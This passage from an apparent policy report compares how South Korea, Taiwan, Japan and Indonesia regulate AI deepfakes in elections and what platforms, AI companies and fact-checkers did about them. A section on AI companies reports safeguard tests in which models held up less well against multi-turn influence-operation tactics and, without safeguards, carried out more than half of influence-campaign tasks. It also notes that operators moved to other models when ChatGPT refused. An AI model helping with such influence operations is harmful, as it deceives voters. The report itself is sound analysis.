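The Korea Times reported the first figure, 129 violations, from an NEC announcement in February 2024. If the 388 requests include those violations, officials found fewer deepfakes per day in the last weeks before the vote than at the start. One would expect the rate to rise if forgers had been saving their work for the end. But the early count may have been high because officials began with a backlog of old posts that had just become illegal.

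The 2025 and 2026 totals are similar, but the NEC counted for about four weeks longer in 2026, so it found about a third fewer posts per day. This doesn't show that the problem was shrinking, because the 2025 election was presidential and the 2026 elections were local. A presidential race has a few nationally known candidates to mock or promote, while local elections have thousands of lesser-known ones, and a fake of a district councillor interests few people outside the district.

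The NEC's search effort also grew. In 2024 the law was new and it had only just formed a task force. It had special teams at national and regional level in 2025, and more staff and better software in 2026. A larger team will find more posts even if people publish the same number. Generative AI tools also improved, so part of the rise after 2024 is probably real, but the totals can't show how much.

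The NEC counts posts rather than distinct videos, so one clip shared by a hundred people can lead to a hundred requests. In the 2025 complaint, the prison images alone accounted for 35 posts. The count also gives equal weight to an image seen by three people and one seen by a million, and to a fan's harmless image and a forged confession. The series therefore measures the NEC's workload. To measure harm, officials would also have to record how many voters saw each item and whether they believed it.

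### The dispute over the ban

Supporters of the ban can point out that people often drop the label when they repost a clip, as they did with Yoon's fake confession. A rule that only requires a label does little about such copies, while the ban covers realistic AI clips with or without one. The ban also lets officials act without first proving that a statement is false, which can take longer than the campaign. In *Every Fake You Make*, Lasse Schuldt opposes blanket bans but concedes that they are practical. He notes that Singapore had secured no criminal convictions under its 2019 law on online falsehoods, perhaps because it is hard to prove that harm was likely.

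Schuldt objects that South Korea punishes the use of a technique, whereas earlier laws in the region punished false statements that were likely to cause harm. He argues that a government which no longer separates harmful from harmless fakes becomes a judge of what is real. Singapore and the European Union offer narrower models. Verfassungsblog describes Singapore's 2024 bill as covering only realistic material that showed a candidate saying or doing something they had not. The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure, makes allowances for satire and exempts people acting in a personal capacity.

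Open Net Korea, the civil-liberties group that had opposed the Yoon investigation, challenged the ban in the Constitutional Court on 1 October 2025. *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025) summarises the group's complaint, which gives examples of speech that the ban can cover even though it deceives nobody about anything important. A campaigner might reconstruct a proven event that nobody filmed, improve the weather in a campaign picture, or use an invented face to criticise a powerful candidate anonymously. The group cites the court's earlier ruling that in political expression "freedom should be the rule and prohibition the exception".

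Satire is the most persuasive example. The NEC disregards a viewer's background knowledge when it judges realism, but satire depends on that knowledge. A realistic picture of a candidate in a crown is funny because everyone knows the candidate isn't a king. The ban doesn't silence satirists, who can still use cartoons, text and ordinary editing. But they risk prison for choosing a more lifelike style during the 90 days it covers, when political satire matters most.

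Open Net Korea also argues that older laws against false statements already cover the harmful cases. Park's case supports this, since the NEC could pursue him for false information before the ban began. The Namhae endorsement by Yoon's avatar is evidence against it, because the NEC could do little about the endorsement even though the law on false statements was already in force. That law may have covered the endorsement but been too uncertain for officials to use quickly.

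The ban offers limited protection against a deepfake released just before the vote. In February 2024 The Korea Times carried a warning that the worst case would be a defamatory deepfake posted the day before an election. If platforms took as long to remove it as they do other illegal posts, even a domestic platform would act only after the vote. The threat of prison may still stop candidates or their staff from posting such a video, because the police can easily find them, but it is a much weaker deterrent to someone posting anonymously from abroad.

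This uneven effect is the most serious practical weakness of the ban. Parties gave up avatars like AI Yoon, and candidates with little money lost a cheap way to make videos. Jung Hee-yong, the People Power Party legislator who obtained the removal figures, wants stronger powers to make global platforms obey South Korean election law. Faster removal would help against anonymous forgers, but it would also apply to satire, and a satirist who won an objection after polling day would already have lost the intended audience.

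The power to remove realistic fakes quickly is easier to defend than prison sentences of up to seven years for making them. An official can restore a post removed by mistake, but fear of prosecution may keep people from publishing lawful material, and nobody records what they decide not to publish. The Assembly could keep the removal power and reserve criminal penalties for people who knowingly deceive voters. Prosecutors would have to prove intent, which would take longer, but they have brought so few deepfake cases that the extra work would be small.

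## Election rules in Taiwan, Japan and Indonesia

Taiwan, Japan and Indonesia regulate AI fakes in campaigns without a general ban like South Korea's. Taiwan's election law lets candidates demand the removal of convincing fakes of themselves. Japan relies on older laws against false statements and on a 2025 law on how platforms handle complaints. Indonesia had no election rule on AI when it voted in 2024, but its Constitutional Court later added one for the pictures candidates use of themselves.

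### Taiwan's removal procedure

In December 2022, the Taipei Times reported that Taiwan's interior ministry had drafted amendments to stop people from using deepfakes to sway elections. The legislature passed new deepfake rules in May 2023, in time for the January 2024 vote, and added matching provisions to the separate law on presidential elections.

Article 51-3 of Taiwan's Public Officials Election and Recall Act defines a deepfake as false speech or conduct of a real person, made by computer synthesis or another technological method and convincing enough for others to believe. The phrase "another technological method" could plausibly include a spliced clip like the Yoon confession, which South Korea's AI-only ban does not cover.

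In Taiwan, candidates, people planning to stand, politicians facing a recall vote and the lead organiser of a recall can ask the police to examine a suspected deepfake of themselves that has appeared on air or online. The applicant fills in a form and pays a fee. If the police conclude that the material is a deepfake, the applicant sends the police report to the broadcaster or platform with a written request for removal, and copies in the election commission running the contest.

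Within two days of receiving the request, a broadcaster must stop airing the clip, and a platform must remove it or restrict access to it. Both must also keep the clip and the data on who posted or paid for it for six months, or longer if there is a lawsuit. A platform that does not act faces a fine of NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (roughly $6,000 to $320,000), and the authorities can fine it again if it still does not comply.

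The article sets a deadline for platforms but not for the police, and it leaves police procedure to interior ministry regulations. It also gives the person who posted the clip no right to object, whereas South Korean users can object within three days of a removal.

Candidates can use the procedure only from the official election notice until the day before the vote. Terry Gou could not have used it against the synthetic endorsement attributed to him in January 2024, both because the endorsement appeared on polling day and because he had already left the race. Even a request made in time could come too late to help. When Taiwan voted on Saturday 28 November 2026, a platform that had received a request on the Friday could lawfully have waited until after the polls closed to act.

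### Prison terms for deepfakes

Article 104 of the same act makes it a crime to spread rumours or falsehoods to get a candidate elected or defeated, if doing so could harm the public or another person. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, which the 2023 amendments raised to seven years for offenders who use a deepfake of a candidate. If the offender acted for profit, a court can increase the sentence by up to half and add a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million.

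These offences are harder to prove than a removal claim, which requires only a convincing fake and a police report. The Changhua District Prosecutors Office said in October 2026 that investigators distinguish opinions from checkable facts and consider whether the suspect tried to verify the claim. Even someone who only forwards a clip can be investigated if they know the claim may be false and spread it widely to influence the vote.

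The criminal law also covers more kinds of material than Article 51-3. *AI生成或深度偽造（Deepfake）影音、圖片、文字妨害選舉公正性案例研究* (2023), a study by Taiwan's Supreme Prosecutors Office (最高檢察署), lists the five-year offence among the laws that can apply to AI-written text and AI-made pictures. A candidate can't use Article 51-3 against a false article because it covers only sound and images of the candidate.

### Three years without a request

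After the policy writer Eddy Yen-Ting Lin urged the CEC's open data advisory group to publish the number of removal requests, it confirmed that there had been none as of May 2026. That period included the 2025 recall votes, when 31 KMT legislators had the right to request removals.

Lin argues that the law protects too few people for too short a time. The official notice usually comes 40 to 120 days before a vote, but foreign influence operations continue all year. The fake recording of Ko Wen-je came out in August 2023, before the procedure was available for the presidential race.

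That explains the Ko case but not the fakes of Lai Ching-te. The official notice of the presidential election campaign came in September 2023, two months before the video in which Lai seemed to endorse his opponents' alliance. Taipei Times' *Police probe ‘deepfake’ blackmail scam* reports that Taiwan's Investigation Bureau called the clip a deepfake and warned that spreading it broke the presidential election law. Fact-checkers had been less definite about the clip. Lai was a candidate, the removal procedure was open, and a government agency had examined the clip. However, the Investigation Bureau is part of the justice ministry, and a removal request needs a report from the police.

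Lin also objects that the article doesn't explain how convincing a clip must be and leaves that judgement to the police rather than a court. An officer may therefore have to decide whether a clip is deception or political satire, which detection software can't determine. An opposition candidate may also hesitate to rely on police who answer to a rival's government.

Proof can be impossible to get, as with the hotel video of Cheng Wen-tsan, which the police could not show to be inauthentic. Cheng was vice-premier and not a candidate, so he could not have used the procedure even with a clear forensic result. But if the police can't reach a conclusion about a video of a candidate, the candidate has no report to send and the platform has no legal duty to act.

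Candidates could more easily deny a fake in public, report it through a platform's own form or file a criminal complaint. The formal procedure required them to pay a fee and wait for the police. Its main benefit was that it set a deadline for platforms, though they might act sooner anyway.

### What changed in November 2026

At the end of August 2026, the digital ministry opened an online reporting system where a candidate with a police report could prove their identity with a digital certificate and file the request.

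One early case suggests that campaigns did not always follow the steps. A paid promotion on Facebook and Threads targeted Chen Su-yueh, the DPP's candidate for magistrate of Changhua County. In the clip, two rival candidates complained about how hard the race was, and an imitation of Chen said she could win it lying down, according to her campaign. On 10 September her team said it had gone to the police and demanded the clip's removal within two days. The campaign showed reporters a police receipt, which is not a forensic report. If it sent the platforms nothing more, the two-day deadline had not started.

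Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate in Taipei, had better results. His campaign reported a deepfake on Threads on 30 October, and the platform removed it the next day. The campaign filed a second request at 11:43 on 5 November, with a police report on a Facebook video that used a clone of his voice. SETN reports that the ministry checked the file within three minutes, sent the request to Meta and notified the election commission. Meta removed the video at 12:56.

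These are the first known removals through the procedure. The 73 minutes for the second one cover only the last step, not the police examination the campaign needed before it could file.

The act's July 2026 amendment changed only the rules on who may stand for office and left the wording of Article 51-3 as it was, so the removals are some evidence that paperwork had been a bigger obstacle than the vague definition. But Shen was an unusual user of the article, as a founder of a disinformation research group and a member of the party that ran the ministry. Two removals for one candidate, in an election with about 19,100 candidates, don't show that a village chief with a similar problem would manage as well.

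After the vote, the interior ministry published a count of police cases, which didn't include the number of removal requests. *選舉期間警受理假訊息316案 移送188件、多集中FB與Threads* (林, 2026) reports 316 cases of election falsehoods, of which police sent 188, with 249 suspects, to prosecutors. Police also found 21 deepfakes, 13 of which involved the election act. An earlier article from 三立新聞網, *候選人根本沒說過！AI深偽影片盯上選舉 警狂抓「219件、176人送辦」* (2026), published on 11 November, could suggest that there were more deepfakes because its headline about them gives a figure of 219 cases, but most of these must have been falsehoods of other kinds.

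The total of 21 is also far below the 500 noxparable videos that journalists counted and the 2,150 AI videos in the government's files. Police count the cases they handle, while the other two figures count posted items. The law's narrow scope widens the gap further. Of the three main noxparable targets that 洪 names (Lai, Tsai and Shen), only Shen was a candidate and could ask for a removal.

Chang Jung-hsin, the head of the National Police Agency, said the election act had explicit rules for deepfake audio and video but not for false text or pictures, and suggested amending it. According to SETN, the ministry will also study compulsory removal and identity checks for false information more generally. Removing text would be a much bigger step than removing a cloned voice. A candidate can say with certainty that they never said something, but many false claims about policy are partly true,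 and an official would have to decide how much falsehood justifies removal.

### A carcinogen with the president's voice

On 24 July 2026 Wei Chun-yu, a former KMT official who makes political satire, released a video about a scandal over contaminated cooking oil. It promoted a KMT protest planned for the next day. In the video, a voice almost identical to President Lai's says "My name is benzopyrene", the name of a chemical found in the oil, and describes the chemical as a proven cause of cancer.

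Wei says police came to his home within two days and asked whether the video was his and whether he would delete it. The National Police Agency says the officers were only checking facts and did not ask him to remove it. The Criminal Investigation Bureau found signs that AI had generated the narration. The interior ministry said the video might break laws on forgery, defamation and personal data.

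The ministry's list, as Lin reports it, contains no election offence. Article 51-3 would not have helped Lai, who was not a candidate. The video also came out 127 days before the vote, before the official notice is usually issued. The seven-year penalty covers only deepfakes of candidates and of people involved in a recall.

The Presidential Office argued that parody is protected but the unauthorised use of someone's voice is not. This argument has some force, because someone could reuse the soundtrack as a fake recording of the president. An impressionist's performance rarely carries the same risk, because listeners can usually hear that it is an imitation.

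Applied as a general rule, though, the distinction would ban a lot of satire. Impressionists don't ask politicians for permission, and their jokes depend on the voice being recognisable. Here the voice was used to blame Lai's government for a food scandal, which is a political opinion. A talking chemical also hardly fits the election law's definition of a convincing fake. A rule against voice clones that listeners could mistake for a real statement would cover the extracted soundtrack but not the original.

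The KMT accused the government of selective enforcement and attempted censorship. Selective enforcement is hard to establish without knowing how police treated similar videos that mocked the opposition. The censorship charge doesn't depend on that comparison, because a police visit two days after someone publishes a joke about the president could discourage other satirists, even if the officers never mentioned removing the video. The video was still online in October, so any pressure on Wei to remove it did not work.

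### Japan's false-statement offences and platform law

Japan's Public Offices Election Act dates from 1950 and has allowed online campaigning since 2013. It does not define deepfakes, so prosecutors would have to bring a case over an altered clip under one of two older offences in Article 235.

In Japan, one offence covers false claims that help a candidate, but only on certain subjects, such as the candidate's career, party membership or endorsements. It carries up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 300,000 yen. The other covers publishing false or distorted facts about a candidate to stop them winning, and carries up to four years in prison or a fine of up to 1 million yen. Neither offence depends on the technology used, so faking a candidate's confession to bribery with a cloned voice could be as illegal as making the same claim in a leaflet.

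Many of the clips from the February 2026 election don't fit the act's rules on false statements. The altered broadcast in which two party leaders danced made no claim about their conduct in office, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the dance itself was a false fact meant to cost them votes. The AI grandmothers gave opinions, not statements of fact. An invented passer-by who praises a candidate is a harder case, because it isn't clear whether someone who doesn't exist can give a false endorsement. The attack videos from the Liberal Democratic Party's 2025 leadership race were outside the act because the party leadership is not a public office.

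The act also requires people who post campaign material on a website to show an email address or another way to contact them. On social media, an account name can be enough, so the requirement does little to identify an anonymous uploader.

Japan's other main tool is the Information Distribution Platform Act, which took effect on 1 April 2025 and expanded an older law on internet providers' liability. The largest services, including those of Google, Meta, TikTok and X, must offer a clear way to complain about posts that violate someone's rights, such as by damaging their reputation or invading their privacy. They must have qualified people review complaints, and they must normally respond within seven days. They must also publish their rules for removing posts and the results. A company that defies a government order to meet these duties can be fined up to 100 million yen (about $600,000).

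The platform must answer the complaint within seven days, but it may leave the post up. Seven days is also more than half of the twelve-day campaign Japan held in February. A voter who complains that an AI video misleads the public has a weaker case than a candidate whose reputation it damages, because the law protects individuals' rights, not the accuracy of political debate.

Under Japan's election rule, when a candidate complains that campaign material is defamatory, the platform can ask the person who posted it to agree to its removal. If that person doesn't object within two days, instead of the seven allowed for other posts, the platform can delete the post without owing them damages. If they do object, the platform has to judge the claim itself, with some risk of a lawsuit whatever it decides. Taiwan's two-day deadline applies to the platform rather than the poster.

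During the February campaign, a professor at the International University of Japan called on social media companies to monitor misinformation more closely and consider suspending payments to users who spread sensational material, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Japan has since decided to require labels on AI campaign material. The requirement is due in March 2027, a month before the next nationwide local elections.

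A labelling requirement would partly address clips like those of the dancing leaders, because it could apply even when a clip contains no provable lie. It would not affect the advertising income that motivates many uploaders.

### Indonesia's general laws

RSIS called the hands-off approach to AI taken by Indonesia's election commission (KPU) in the 2024 campaign surprising, given how many deepfakes were already circulating. The KPU's inaction was partly due to gaps in the 2017 election law, which did not mention AI. The law's bans on insulting candidates and inciting hostility applied to candidates, campaign teams and organisers, so they did not cover an anonymous TikTok user who posted a fake.

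Indonesia's communications ministry issued a circular on AI ethics in December 2023, two months before the election. It asked companies to use AI transparently and responsibly but created no penalties of its own. Existing rules were also poorly suited to AI-generated people, as Prabowo's advert with AI-generated children had shown.

Police could still use general criminal law. The most relevant provision is Article 35 of the Electronic Information and Transactions Law, which forbids creating or altering electronic information so that others will treat it as authentic. The maximum penalty is 12 years in prison and a fine of 12 billion rupiah (about $700,000), heavier than the penalties for campaign deepfakes in South Korea and Taiwan. The provision covers far more than elections and has no special procedure for removing a clip before people vote.

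Police have used it against deepfakes. In early 2025 they arrested a man in Lampung province over fake videos of Prabowo offering government aid, which the man allegedly used to collect fees from victims. Such fraud leaves identifiable victims and payment records. The fake speech in Arabic flattered Prabowo and took nobody's money, so people had less reason to complain and police had less evidence to follow.

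Indonesia's Constitutional Court has narrowed other offences. When Indonesians voted in February 2024, a 1946 law still punished people who spread false news that caused public disorder. The court struck it down five weeks later. In April 2025 it ruled that a similar offence in the electronic information law applies only when a falsehood causes physical unrest, not an uproar online. These rulings protect critics of the government, who had often faced such charges, but they also mean a political fake is not criminal simply because it is false and widely shared.

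Data protection law could affect campaign software. Fulcrum describes an app from Prabowo's digital team that generated pictures of supporters posing with the candidates. Users had to provide personal information, which a campaign could later use to target them. Indonesia passed a data protection law in 2022, but organisations had until October 2024 to comply, eight months after the presidential vote.

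### The court's ruling on candidates' pictures

On 2 January 2025 Indonesia's Constitutional Court partly granted a petition about the election law's definition of campaigning. The law defines it as persuading voters by offering a candidate's vision, mission, programme or "self-image". The court ruled that self-image must mean an original, recent photo or picture of the candidate without excessive AI manipulation. It reasoned that heavily altered pictures could mislead voters and undermine honest and fair elections.

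The ruling addressed a kind of complaint the court had heard before. In 2019 a losing candidate for Indonesia's regional upper chamber asked it to overturn a rival's win, partly because the rival had edited her ballot photograph to look more attractive. The court rejected the case. AI makes this kind of editing easier, but officials must still interpret the word "excessively" to decide how much smoothing of wrinkles is acceptable.

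Prabowo's cartoon would be a more important test of the ruling. A literal reading would cover the chubby-cheeked Midjourney drawing, because it is neither an original picture of the candidate nor a lightly edited one. A narrower reading would limit the ruling to realistic pictures, since a cartoon can't deceive voters about what a candidate looks like. This fits the court's concern about misleading voters better, but it departs from the ruling's wording. The KPU could settle the question in its campaign regulations.

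On either reading, the ruling covers how campaigns present their own candidates. It does not create a way to remove a deepfake of an opponent made by someone outside the campaign, and it would also be hard to apply to the Suharto video because Suharto was not a candidate. The ruling interprets a definition and adds no new penalty. It came too late for both of Indonesia's 2024 elections, and the next national vote is due in 2029.

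### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, Article 51-3 | A convincing fake of a candidate or a person involved in a recall, before polling day | Police examine the clip, then the candidate asks the platform to remove it | Two days from the request | Fine of NT$10 million for the platform, repeatable | No requests by May 2026; two known removals by 5 November, both for Shen |
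| Taiwan, Article 104 | A harmful falsehood meant to sway a vote, spread with a deepfake of a candidate | Courts | None before the vote | Seven years in prison, more if done for profit | Police found 13 deepfakes involving the election act in 2026 |
| Japan, Article 235 | False facts meant to defeat a candidate, or certain false claims meant to help one | Courts | None before the vote | Four years in prison | Written for ordinary falsehoods; no separate offence for deepfakes |
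| Japan, platform law | A complaint that a post violates someone's rights | The platform | Normally seven days to answer | Fine of 100 million yen for defying a government order | In force since April 2025 |
| Indonesia, electronic information law | Creating or altering data so that it seems authentic | Courts | None before the vote | 12 years in prison and a fine of 12 billion rupiah | An arrest in 2025 over a scam with a synthetic Prabowo |
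| Indonesia, 2025 court ruling | A campaign picture of a candidate that AI has excessively altered | Election authorities, under rules still to be tested | None | None in the ruling itself | No national election since the ruling |

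## What platforms, AI companies and fact-checkers did

Election law in Taiwan, Japan and Indonesia left most decisions about a suspect clip to private organisations. An AI company could refuse to generate it, a platform could label or remove it, and a fact-checker could tell people it was false. All three could act faster than a court. But the companies wrote their own rules, and outsiders could seldom check whether they followed those rules.

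### What the platforms promised

On 16 February 2024, Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon, X, OpenAI, TikTok and other companies announced an agreement on AI-made images, video and audio that could deceive voters (Bond, 2024, *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections*). Taiwan had voted a month earlier and Indonesia two days earlier, so South Korea's April election was the first of these national votes that the agreement could affect. The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* puts the number of signatories at 27. They pledged to develop detection tools together, address the spread of deceptive material and educate the public. Midjourney, whose software generated Prabowo's cartoon, did not sign at the launch.

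PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* suggests that vague, non-binding commitments helped persuade a varied group of companies to sign. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, later tried to check whether the companies had kept these commitments. Several commitments used phrases such as "this might include", the companies did not have to report progress, and the accord gave independent groups no way to audit them. Even when a company reported substantial progress, the institute often could not verify it.

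The platforms also had their own rules. In November 2023, Google began requiring election advertisers to disclose realistic AI material, and Meta did the same in January 2024. That March, YouTube extended the disclosure requirement to ordinary uploaders. TikTok banned political advertising. X had a rule against misleading synthetic media and relied on Community Notes, which are user-written corrections that appear once people who usually disagree rate them as helpful. LINE, Taiwan's most popular messaging app, let users forward suspicious messages to an official account that returned fact-checkers' findings, but a clip could still spread from a family chat group without anyone submitting it.

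Advertising rules did not apply to most of the well-known fakes, because people uploaded them as ordinary posts. The platforms' clearest successes were account removals, such as YouTube's suspension of the channels that posted 490 videos about Tsai Ing-wen within a week. Outsiders can't easily judge the scale of these removals, as Meta's dispute with Taiwanese officials over 2,700 Threads accounts showed. Meta made this harder in August 2024 when it closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let researchers follow public pages and groups. GIJN quotes election monitor Rasto Kuzel calling the tool "absolutely crucial" to his organisation's research.

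The platforms' own statistics can be misleading. Two weeks before South Korea's local elections of June 2026, TikTok said that, of the content it removed, it had found 99 per cent before receiving a complaint and had removed 86 per cent of that before anyone viewed it, according to DigitalToday. Both percentages leave out everything TikTok failed to remove, so they could have been just as high if it had missed half the fakes on its service. They also cover every kind of banned content, not only election material.

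### How labels work and how they get lost

A platform can label an AI image automatically if the software that made it left a mark in the file. Many large companies use a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The image generator writes a record of how it made the image and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image. It then signs the record with a secret key. A platform can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the image has changed since.

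Like other metadata, the record is lost in a screenshot and often when a platform compresses an upload. The signature makes changes to the record detectable, but a forger can still delete it, and a file that has lost its record looks the same as one that never had one.

A watermark is harder to remove by accident than a C2PA record. Google's SynthID slightly changes the pixels across an image, in a pattern that people can't see but a detector can recognise. The pattern is part of the picture, so it can survive a screenshot. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would add SynthID to its images while keeping C2PA records, which hold more information. It also offered a public tool that checks an image for both, but the tool can recognise only images from OpenAI's own products. A determined forger can still strip both marks.

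An AI image gets a label only if the AI tool marks the file, the mark survives copying, the platform looks for it, and the platform shows the result to users. If each step worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, about 66 per cent of AI images would be labelled.

In autumn 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested whether platforms label AI content. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material made with their own AI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second audit in March 2026, for which a reporter posted more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about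 a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105.

Part of the problem was that companies marked their files in different ways. Meta's AI tool wrote a plain metadata tag instead of a C2PA record. Instagram recognised the tag on some images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to *AI disclosure on social media* by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

The audits did not test election material, and they probably overstate how often a platform would label a deliberate fake. The reporter used tools whose makers had promised to support labelling, and she or he did not try to disguise the output. A forger can use free software that adds no mark, or remove the mark before posting. A voter therefore can't treat a missing label as a sign that a clip is real.

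### South Korea's voluntary bodies

South Korean officials could order illegal posts removed, but they depended on the platforms to act quickly. In early 2024, Google Korea, Meta, TikTok, Naver, Kakao and others formed a voluntary council on election deepfakes (Asia Business Daily's *Big Tech Companies Including Nekao Form Voluntary Council to Counter Election Deepfakes*). In March, the South Korean companies Naver, Kakao and SK Communications adopted a joint declaration promising to find malicious deepfakes and act on them promptly (Asia Business Daily's *Nakao Adopts Joint Declaration to Prevent Malicious Election Deepfakes*).

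The government was more involved in the 2026 local elections. Until the vote, the media regulator ran a joint body with the platforms to get false reports deleted and blocked quickly, according to DigitalToday. The platforms still followed their own procedures. TikTok had a direct channel to the NEC's cybercrime team, but its staff checked each request against TikTok's guidelines and South Korean law before deciding whether to remove anything. TikTok also consulted Lead Stories, a fact-checking organisation, but made the final decision itself. To curb organised commenting, Naver closed the comments under political articles from 19 March until polling day, DigitalToday reported.

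The ministry's figures from a week before the vote covered the NEC's removal requests but not how quickly platforms met them, so it is unclear whether the joint body made a difference. Events after the election give some reason to doubt that it did. A law that took effect in July 2026 required large platforms to have a system for handling false information. Two months later, only one of the nine platforms designated by the regulator, the online forum DCInside, had handed over its policy and records. Google, Meta, X, TikTok, Naver and Kakao were among those that had not. The regulator's chairman told legislators that it lacked the means to compel them (서, 2026, *플랫폼 9곳 중 1곳만 자율규제 자료 제출…방미통위원장 "강제수단 미비"*).

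KISO, the South Korean internet industry's self-regulation body, asked its members that autumn to remove three items under the new law. One was an AI-made fake newspaper that distorted the history of the 1980 Gwangju uprising. YouTube judges such cases by its own policies, which led to complaints that domestic companies were treated more strictly (변, 2026, *KISO 허위조작정보 조치 사례 나왔다…입법조사처는 “규제 재정비 필요”*).

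### AI companies' rules

In January 2024, OpenAI (2024) banned applications for political campaigning, chatbots that pretended to be candidates, and applications that discouraged people from voting. That month it enforced the rules against the developer of a bot imitating Dean Phillips, a candidate for the Democratic nomination in the United States. In Indonesia, OpenAI was still investigating when people voted.

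Prabowo's campaign used its OpenAI-based platform to help 15,000 volunteer "cyber troops" track online opinion and share AI art, according to Reuters' *How Generative AI is transforming Indonesia's election* (2024). His side also launched a chatbot in December 2023 but soon took it down because it had said Indonesia's state ideology has seven principles instead of five. No AI company prompted the withdrawal.

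These two cases fit Duffy's observation that no digital platform has enforced its rules equally around the world, but they are too few to prove that OpenAI policed American politics more strictly. Rules are also hard to enforce when a customer builds an app and sells it to candidates. The AI company may see only a request for a speech about rice prices, not the contract showing who will deliver it.

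By 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had narrowed their bans. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* permits help with slogans and with speeches that a person will deliver. It forbids producing campaign messages at scale, choosing which voter should get which message, and running campaign chatbots for the public. A candidate in Indonesia could therefore use OpenAI's models to draft a speech, but the rules would ban Anies Baswedan's WhatsApp chatbot. They would also ban AI Anno if it ran on an OpenAI model, even though it was openly an avatar.

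In 2024 Anthropic prohibited users from promoting candidates or parties with Claude. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced this rule with bans on deception and voter targeting, because users had complained that it obstructed research and political writing. The change makes it easier for honest campaigners to use Claude, but it requires Anthropic to recognise deception, which may not be apparent from a single request.

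Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that two of its models responded appropriately to 100 and 99.8 per cent of 600 election prompts, half of them harmful and half legitimate. In longer conversations that imitated the tactics of an influence operation, the rates fell to 94 and 90 per cent. An operator can keep trying, however, and if each attempt had an independent 6 per cent chance of getting help, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 71 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation leaves out monitoring, which might get the account suspended first.

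The company also tested whether its models could run a whole influence campaign without human prompting. With safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, two models completed more than half of the tasks, though they would still have needed substantial human direction. This matters because people can run downloadable models on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor use or suspend accounts.

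ChatGPT's refusal did not stop the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, which probably used Chinese models instead, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). Refusals therefore protect voters only to the extent that other models are worse or harder to use. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for pictures of leading American politicians in the month before the November 2024 election, but some of those users may have made the pictures elsewhere. Other companies were less strict. In early 2024, Google's only restriction on campaigns' use of its Bard chatbot was a ban on misinformation. In June 2026, xAI, which makes Grok, still had no clear election policy, according to *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026).

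The companies' work on election questions also focused on the Americas. OpenAI arranged live results for the United States and Brazil, and Anthropic planned banners pointing voters in both countries to reliable information. Neither company's 2026 election statement mentioned a similar service for Taiwan, which voted in the same month as the United States.

### How fact-checkers work

Journalists at the Taiwan FactCheck Center collect suspicious posts from social media and from readers. They choose claims that evidence can settle, look for the earliest version of each, and contact the people or agencies involved. They then publish a report with the evidence and a verdict. Facebook used verdicts from the Center and other partner organisations to add warnings to posts and show those posts to fewer people.

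Cofacts, a Taiwanese volunteer project, runs a chatbot on LINE that checks suspicious messages users forward from private chats. The software searches a public database for similar messages. If a volunteer has already answered one, the user can get the answer and its sources within seconds. If not, the user can add the message to the database, where it waits until a volunteer has time to research it.

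Mafindo, an Indonesian anti-hoax organisation, grew out of a Facebook group where members post and discuss suspected hoaxes. Its fact-checkers check the claims, publish the results on a website and share them with news organisations. Six days before Indonesia's 2024 vote, Mafindo's co-founder Aribowo Sasmito told Reuters that disinformation had been "limited compared to the 2019 election". The comparison is useful because Mafindo had observed both campaigns, but it learns of hoaxes in private groups only if someone reports them.

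The Japan Fact-check Center opened in 2022 with funding from Google and Yahoo Japan. Its editors select widely shared claims and rate them on a scale from accurate to false, with a separate verdict for claims that lack evidence. Google therefore helps fund checks on videos that may be earning advertising revenue on YouTube, which it owns. The Center can reduce this conflict of interest by publishing its evidence, but it can't remove it.

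### The vote-count rumours of January 2024

Rumours that the DPP would rig the count began weeks before Taiwan's presidential election of 13 January 2024. Nearly half of the fraud claims that the Taiwan FactCheck Center debunked in that period repeated or resembled rumours from earlier elections, according to *Dissecting the false claims of electoral fraud* (Li, 2024). These included claims about special ink and ballot boxes with secret openings. One genuine video from December 2018 showed a legislator questioning an official about a counting rule. The authorities had corrected the rule before the 2020 election, but viewers in 2024 could easily think it still applied.

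A larger wave of rumours began on polling day, mainly on YouTube and TikTok. One video showed a poll worker taking a stack of ballots from a big black bag. Other posts showed tally sheets or pointed to strange numbers in television coverage. People then combined the clips into one video that drew millions of viewers. Both losing candidates conceded that night, but the rumours kept spreading.

Most of these clips showed real events, often mistakes that staff had quickly corrected, with a false explanation. One TikTok video joined separate scenes of the count so that poll workers seemed to add votes deliberately, which needs only ordinary editing. Deepfake detectors and AI labels would therefore have helped little.

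The Center's staff identified the polling stations in the footage and interviewed poll workers and observers. They then compared the totals recorded there with those from television stations and the Central Election Commission. They could do this because Taiwan has no postal voting and counts its ballots in public at the polling stations. Workers hold up each paper and announce the vote while party representatives watch, so fact-checkers can use witnesses and paperwork to disprove a false claim about a particular table. Popular YouTubers, including Froggy Chiu, made videos explaining the process and citing the fact-checks.

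Li reports that the wave receded within a few days but does not say how long individual corrections took. They may have come within hours for a clip showing a recognisable polling station, and later for others. Deepfakes could take longer. At a seminar that GIJN covered, Caro Kriel of the Thomson Foundation, which had commissioned a study of the election, said that it took seven days to get a definitive answer on one of them.

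### Did civil society stop the 2024 campaign?

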